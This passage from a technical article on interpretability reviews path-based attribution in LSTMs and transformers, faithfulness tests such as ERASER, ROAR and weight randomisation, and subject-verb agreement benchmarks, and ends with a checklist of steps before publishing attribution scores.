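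Redundancy would explain this disagreement. If ten other units supply the same information, removing one unit changes little, but its path still contributes to the score. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues overstate their finding when they call these the only two units that matter over short distances. They compared units only along the main path, which accounts for less than half of the positive scores even in the shortest sentences.

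Lakretz and colleagues also found that unit 1150 stays active from the subject to the verb. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number from the second noun. The path scores can't show this because the path method varies only the subject's number. A unit that does the same thing for singular and plural subjects therefore gets almost no credit, even if the main path depends on it.

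### Holding the other gates at their averages

A high path score doesn't prove that the path is enough to produce the correct verb. To test this, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues computed only the candidates on the chosen path from the sentence itself. They set all the gates and all the other candidates to their averages over the dataset. They used averages because zeros would have closed the gates and blocked the path. The table gives accuracy on sentences with a prepositional phrase, first for two kinds of sentence and then averaged over all four:

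| What the network computes normally | Singular subject, plural noun | Plural subject, singular noun | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full model) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Only the subject's path | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Everything except the subject's path | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Everything except the second noun's path | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Without the subject's path, mean accuracy falls to chance. The drop to 0.24 is more informative, since the network now usually follows the wrong noun. The subject's path alone reaches 0.70, only a little over halfway from chance to the full model's accuracy. The path is clearly necessary, but other paths also contribute a good deal to accuracy.

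Removing the second noun's path raises the network's score from 0.87 to 0.93, but Lakretz and colleagues measured a mean of 0.94 for the unaltered network on this type of sentence. It is unclear why the "full model" scores lower here, so the improvement may only undo some damage that the test caused.

Averaging also preserves some of what the gates contribute. All the sentences follow one template, so if the averages are specific to each position, the forget gate at "near" still has a value suited to a preposition. The test then shows how well the network does with gating that isn't tailored to the individual sentence.

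### What relevance propagation found

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, studied the same network with the relevance-propagation rule that gives gates no credit. Hao also started from the difference between the two verb scores, but scored every word in full, not just the subject's number, and counted how often the subject had the largest absolute score.

Across ten sentence types, this count rose with the network's accuracy (correlation 0.65). Hao concluded that the network succeeds by matching verbs with their subjects rather than by relying on accidental patterns in the training text. The individual figures are less convincing. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, the network chose the correct verb 84% of the time, but the subject had the largest score in only 32% of sentences and the other noun in 28%.

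Much of the remaining relevance went to "the", which has the same form before singular and plural nouns. Its score mostly offset the noun's, with a correlation of −0.73 between the two. "The" may still help to identify the subject, since capitalising it at the start of the sentence raised accuracy on these sentences from 65% to 84%. The path method can't detect such help, because "the" has no grammatical number to vary.

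The network did worst on sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", with 69% correct, or 57% without "that". In these sentences, the second noun scored higher than the subject even when the verb was correct, and Hao attributes the small margin over chance to a shortcut. In "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", "knows" and "and" received high scores. Relying on these words is a sound strategy because "knows" already shows that the subject is singular.

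### Longer sentences and larger models

The number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between subject and verb. By the same counting that gives 16 and 41,561, ten words between them would give about 1.1 billion paths, before splitting any into units. The method also requires choosing the concept in advance and finding a neutral version of it. Grammatical number suits this well because nouns come in pairs such as "boy" and "boys", but irony has no obvious neutral midpoint.

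*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the full list of paths with a greedy search for the transformer BERT. The search starts with all paths from a word to the output, picks the position in the first layer that keeps the most influence, and then does the same for each later layer. The selected paths went through skip connections, which copy a vector past the attention step, about three times as often as through attention heads. A greedy search can miss the strongest path if that path starts through a position that looks weak.

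*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the strongest path without listing them all. Backpropagation normally adds up the contributions of the paths that meet at each part of the network. The method takes the largest contribution instead, and its running time is proportional to the number of connections. In BERT's last layer, 76% of the strongest-path gradient for the subject went through the keys, the vectors that help determine how much attention a word receives. But the method uses the gradient only at the actual input, so it is exposed to saturation.

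*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same path score as the LSTM study, including the average along the line. Its search keeps a list of partial paths, each with an upper limit on the score of any path that continues it, and always extends the one with the highest limit. Once a complete path is at the top of the list, no unexplored path can score higher. On a laptop, the search found the strongest of about $10^{28}$ paths in a small digit classifier.

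In another digit classifier, one unit was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the class score for 3, because strong positive and negative paths through it cancelled. A single score for the unit would have hidden these paths. Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models.

Work on agreement in current language models usually scores individual parts or connections, then traces routes among the highest-scoring ones. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues did this for Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter transformer, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). They ranked units with *RelP* (2025), which adapts relevance propagation to this purpose, then added a few by hand and removed the redundant ones. To trace a unit's route, they changed its value and measured the effect on the verb, then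 repeated this while preventing one attention head from passing the change on. Any effect that disappeared must have gone through that head.

Yao and colleagues ended up with 18 units and one attention head. Setting these to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing their values with those from the same sentence with the opposite subject number moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. They don't regard this as the complete mechanism, since a second head and some units at the preposition also carry number. Ten of the 18 units act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns but about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns. This is a close parallel in a transformer to the LSTM's singular default.

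## Testing whether the scores are right

The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a standard collection of newsgroup posts, and 11 of those are in the electronics group. A network trained to sort the posts by topic could therefore use the name as evidence of electronics. In one such post, relevance propagation marked "Kolstad" as relevant, but a person marking relevant words by hand did not. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, use this example to show how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. The score is implausible because a surname has nothing to do with electronics, but it is probably faithful to the network.

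An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They conclude that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs.

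### Removing words and keeping words

If a network relied on certain words, removing them should change its output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two measures on this idea and applied them to seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring words:

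$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(x) - P(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(x) - P(r \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a network gives "I hate the movie" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.40 without "hate" and 0.90 for "hate" alone. The comprehensiveness of "hate" is the drop from removing it, 0.55, where higher is better. Its sufficiency is the drop from keeping only that word, 0.05, where lower is better. Both measures depend on how many of the highest-scoring words are removed or kept, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged over several cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50%.

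One of the methods they compared was LIME, which removes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The weights of the linear model become the word scores. In the table, the match with people's marks is high when the marked words rank above the others:

| Scores | Film reviews, match with people's marks | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | SNLI, comprehensiveness | SNLI, sufficiency |
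|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention matched people's marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. On SNLI, the words it ranked highest preserved the prediction less well than random words did. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, but it had an advantage because it fits its scores to the effects of removing words, which the test also measures.

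A good sufficiency score may only show that a network behaves strangely on fragments of text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient × input score as long as the prediction stayed the same. For a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, a network that answered questions about a paragraph correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. With the question reduced to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, better than the full question's 0.

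On SNLI, the hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People who saw the shortened entailment pairs got 28% right, compared with 76% for the full pairs. Feng and colleagues think the networks stayed confident because they had never been trained to have low confidence on fragments. When the researchers gave the question-answering network this training, its accuracy on full questions didn't fall, but the shortest questions that kept the answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Which words are enough to keep the answer therefore depends partly on how the network treats inputs it would never receive in use.

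### The objection that shortened texts are abnormal

Hase and colleagues make this objection more precise. The removal causes the change in output, since nothing else about the input is different. But the size of the change can depend on accidents of training, while people expect it to reflect what the network learned.

One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token as the input, and the training data never determined the model's output for it. If one random start gives the mask token a 0.2 probability of being positive, a word with a probability of 0.95 gets an erasure score of 0.75. If another random start gives the mask token 0.9, the same word scores only 0.05.

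Hase and colleagues also removed the same random tokens in five different ways and compared how accurate the networks remained. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or prevented the network from attending to them. On sentiment sentences, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Replacements sampled from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of more abnormal input, but this is doubtful for sampled replacements, which can produce a normal sentence with a different meaning.

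One remedy is to train the network on shortened inputs as well. It sees each example twice, once whole and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of word sets found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Much of the original figure may therefore have come from the ordinary network's inability to handle shortened inputs. But the remedy produces a different network, so it can't be used to explain one already in use.

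A developer can also exploit the abnormality of cut texts to raise a network's scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether the test has cut the input and adjusts the output accordingly. On articles about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of gradient scores from 0.15 to 0.61 and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing accuracy on whole texts. Removal scores are therefore a poor way to compare networks whose developers had a reason to optimise those scores.

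### Retraining after the removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, answers the objection by retraining. The procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Score the inputs of every example in the training and test data.
2. Remove the same share of the highest-scoring inputs from each example.
3. Train a new network on what remains.
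4. Measure its accuracy, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

The new network is trained with inputs removed, so a drop in accuracy means that those inputs held information about the label. On artificial data, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the inputs were gone and the removal reached the informative ones.

But ROAR no longer tests the network that someone wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR on image classifiers, notes that it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. These can differ from the features that one network relied on. Suppose a network relies on "dreadful" in reviews that always contain "pathetic" too. If we remove "dreadful" everywhere, the new network can learn from "pathetic" and be just as accurate. A correct score for "dreadful" would then fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may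 not drop until all the redundant inputs are gone. One real example is the GloVe dimension that a tagger relied on but a retrained tagger didn't need.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR results can also improve when a score map has gained no information about the model's decisions. They altered finished maps without using the model or the data, and the results often improved. On three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to do better. Averaging each word's score with its neighbours' might have a similar effect on text, because ROAR would then remove whole phrases.

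### Randomising the weights

A score that explains what a network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tests this by randomizing all the weights at once, one layer after another until the whole network is random, and single layers while the rest stay intact. A second test compares the original network's scores with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the inputs.

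Some well-known image methods fail these tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, gives maps that don't depend on the weights or the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Integrated gradients do much better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between an image classifier's original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

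Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that the scores are right, because any method that turns the weights into arbitrary numbers would also pass. Failing doesn't prove that a method ignores the trained weights, because large embeddings can keep the ranking the same even when the gradients change. Suppose two words have embeddings of one number each, 10 and 0.1. The gradients are 0.5 and 0.6 after training, and 0.3 and −0.4 after randomisation. Gradient × input gives 5 and 0.06 before randomisation, and 3 and −0.04 after. The first word dominates both times because its embedding is much larger.

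Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, and the plain gradient passed too. Results from images may therefore not hold for text.

### Tests with a known answer

Poerner and colleagues devised two tests in which the right answer comes from the data, so nobody has to mark the relevant words by hand. For the first, they shuffled the sentences of many test documents, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had a trained network classify each one. If the network chooses "electronics", the highest-scoring word should come from an electronics post.

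The second uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the highest-scoring word should be the subject. The table shows how often each method found the right place in an LSTM:

| Scores | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.73 |
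| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Erasure to zero, one word at a time | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Erasure to zero, seven words at a time | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to the gates | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Always the word before the verb | – | 0.66 |

Erasing seven words at a time improves the scores for newsgroup posts, probably because several words indicate the same topic. In the agreement test it makes them worse, because the subject then shares its score with its neighbours. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, runs the network on pieces of up to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. It did best on the hybrids but can't detect a dependence that spans more than six words.

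In the last row, a rule that ignores the network finds the subject 66% of the time, more often than the gradient norm does. The hybrid test has a similar weakness when there are only two classes. With restaurant and shop reviews, a randomly chosen word was in a right sentence 70% of the time for the LSTM.

The answers are also imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and "few" is a good clue that a plural verb will follow, though it isn't the subject. A method that correctly reports a network's reliance on "few" loses a point, so comparisons between methods can be wrong too, although Poerner and colleagues consider them more reliable than the absolute figures. Arithmetic tasks with a known formula avoid this problem, and so do planted tokens if the experimenter confirms that the network uses them.

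Ding and Koehn extended the agreement test to large language models of their time. They counted a score as plausible if the noun it ranked highest had the predicted grammatical number. A language model's choice of verb depends on many things besides number, so they replaced its output layer with a small classifier that predicts only singular or plural. This isolates the grammatical question, but the score then explains the classifier's prediction rather than the language model's choice of the next word.

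They also tested whether the scores stay the same when, in their view, they should. In one test they swapped nouns for others of the same kind, such as "nun" for "woman". In the other they trained a smaller network to imitate the original and compared the two networks' scores. The table gives the results on artificial sentences, as the share of plausible cases and then as two correlations:

| Network and score | Plausible | After swapping nouns | In the smaller network |
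|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 30% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 95% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 89% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 72% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 85% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

SmoothGrad tripled the share of plausible cases in the LSTM, but its scores were slightly less stable than those of gradient × input when the nouns changed.

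Stability is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A method that always scores the last word 1 and the others 0 would be perfectly stable. A network might also respond differently to "nun" and "woman", and a smaller network may reach the same predictions in another way. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption that equal predictions imply equal reasoning among those behind the field's tests, but they don't endorse it.

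One of Ding and Koehn's sentences begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact". The methods may all have been wrong, or the transformer may have relied on "recovery", which is also singular. Changing "recovery" to "recoveries" and running the transformer again would help show which explanation is right.

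### A limit on what the scores can reveal

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that some scores can't be used to answer certain questions about a model reliably, however carefully they are computed. The theorem has three main assumptions. The scores satisfy conservation, meaning they add up to the change in output from the reference. They are linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the models' scores. The model could be any member of a rich class of functions, and neural networks easily form such a class. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet the first two conditions.

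The questions are about how the model's output would change if an input changed, such as whether the output would rise if we raised one input slightly. In the worst case, a rule for answering them from the scores does no better than random guessing.

Two models can give an input the same score under conservation but respond in opposite directions when that input changes slightly. Suppose each model has one input, $a$, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model's output is $S = a$. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at $a = 0.5$, then falls in a straight line to 1 at $a = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 overall, so conservation gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But if both lines continue past $a = 1$, raising the input slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

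The plain gradient would answer this question correctly. It lacks conservation, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But it would fail on other questions, such as what happens when a word disappears. The theorem also describes the worst case among all models that could have produced the scores, and trained networks may behave more regularly than that. Its practical lesson is to decide on the exact question first. Running the model on the changed inputs will often answer that question directly.

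### Testing the scores of large language models

Removing words always has some effect, so a large drop in the output means little without a comparison. For this reason, Basu and Chakraborty compared each selection of words with 50 random sets in ICE. If $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, the share of it that the kept words preserve is

$$\frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

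In one example, attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a phrase about a witty film. The full phrase scores 0.78 and an empty input scores 0.50. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the two selected words preserve 79% of the difference between the full phrase and the empty input, and they do better than 92% of the random sets. Filling the gaps with words from other examples gives a score of 0.61, so the two words preserve only 39% of the difference and do better than 68% of the random sets.

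In 5 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, changing how words were removed moved attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. When words were deleted, attention or gradient scores beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of 56 cases. Attention did better than the gradient on short sentiment sentences in all seven models when the other words were deleted, but on SNLI with filled gaps, the gradient in Llama 3.2 beat 83% of the random sets, almost twice as many as attention did.

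The wording of the prompt also changed the results. For GPT-2 on SNLI, the gradient's rate ranged from 15% to 69% across three prompts. GPT-2 labelled only about a third of the pairs correctly, which is no better than chance for three classes, so there was little correct reasoning to detect. Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between a score's success in this test and its match with the words people had marked, which is further evidence that plausibility can't be used to measure faithfulness.

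Huang and Chan measured how unfair it is to compare methods when the test keeps more of the text for one than for another. On film reviews, they used an earlier measure that treats each word's score as the probability of keeping that word. The test kept 80 words on average with random scores, but only about 20 with several gradient methods. The random scores got the better result, 0.13 against 0.09.

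Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average rises from 0.37 to 0.53, and their order stays the same. The remaining words may still form abnormal inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful score. The first, "validity", requires that the change used to test the score be of a kind that the model encountered in training or was explicitly regularised to handle. The second, "agreement", requires that the effect predicted by the scores be within a stated tolerance of the measured effect. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word is a valid change for it. Deleting a word from the input of an ordinary language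 model would usually not be valid.

The proposal makes clear what a test has to assume, but a score can agree with a test trivially. If a word's score is the change in output when we mask it, the score will predict the effect of masking that word. A real test needs changes that were not used to compute the score. In the earlier example of $S = \max(a, b)$, each input has an erasure score of 0, but removing both lowers $S$ from 1 to 0.

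### What carries over to hidden states, attention and gates

People can mark "hate" as the word that should matter, but they have no way to judge which of ESIM's 600 gate values at "nap" should matter, and the same is true of most hidden units. They can partly judge alignments between words, for example by marking that "nap" conflicts with "playing", but comparing scores with these marks only measures whether the scores are plausible. Gate scores can therefore be tested only by intervening on the gates or by planting a known answer and checking whether the scores recover it.

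When high-scoring gates are changed to test their scores, the effect should be compared with that of changing random gates from the same layer, of the same kind and at the same word. This matching matters because changing a forget gate usually has more effect when the memory it controls is large than when it is almost empty. The replacement values should lie in the range that the gates take on real text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a similar limit for changes to a model's internal concepts. The test described for subject-verb agreement, which held most of an LSTM's gates at their averages, is an example of an intervention on gates.

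The experimenter also has to decide which parts of the model to recompute after the change. In one version of Huang and Chan's test, the model recomputes its attention after words are removed, and in the other, attention stays at its original values. The first version includes the effect of attention moving elsewhere, while the second mainly isolates the effect of losing the words' content. The same choice arises with LSTMs, because closing a gate at "nap" changes the hidden state there, which changes every gate at the next word. Recomputing the later gates gives the closed gate's total effect, while holding them fixed gives only its effect through the memory and the other contents.

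Testing scores by retraining doesn't work for hidden units and gates, because the unit with the same number may have a different function in the retrained network.

Randomising the weights can also test scores for hidden states, attention and gates, but some patterns will remain for structural reasons. For example, the forget gate's gradient at the first word is zero with either trained or random weights. Plotting the curves of several random networks beside those of the trained one shows which features come from the architecture.

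Planted answers, as in the coin game with the Moneybag, are the strongest way to test gate scores. Experimenters could do the same for other tasks by building a network in which certain information can reach the output only through one gate. A standard LSTM has several routes for the same information, so the experimenter would first have to close the gate and confirm that the output depends on it.

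### Checks before publishing a score

1. Write down the question as a change and an outcome, such as how far the score of "negative" would fall if one forget gate had its average value. If running the network can answer it directly, do that.
2. Check the calculation. Change one number slightly and compare the result with the derivative. For a method with conservation, check that the scores add up to the right total.
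3. State every choice that affects the score: the output, the reduction to one number, the reference value and, for gates and attention, whether the derivative is taken before or after the sigmoid or softmax.
4. Compute the scores again with random weights, and don't interpret any pattern that remains.
5. Try the method on a planted answer in a network of the same design, after confirming that the network uses it.
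6. Change the highest-scoring parts of the real network, and compare the effect with that of many random sets of the same size and kind. Test both removing the parts and keeping only them.
7. Repeat step 6 with a second replacement value. If the results conflict, report both and leave the question open.
8. When comparing methods, make sure that each one's test removes the same amount.
9. Use examples chosen at random and, for claims about a type of network, several training runs.
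10. Report any match with people's marks separately, as plausibility.
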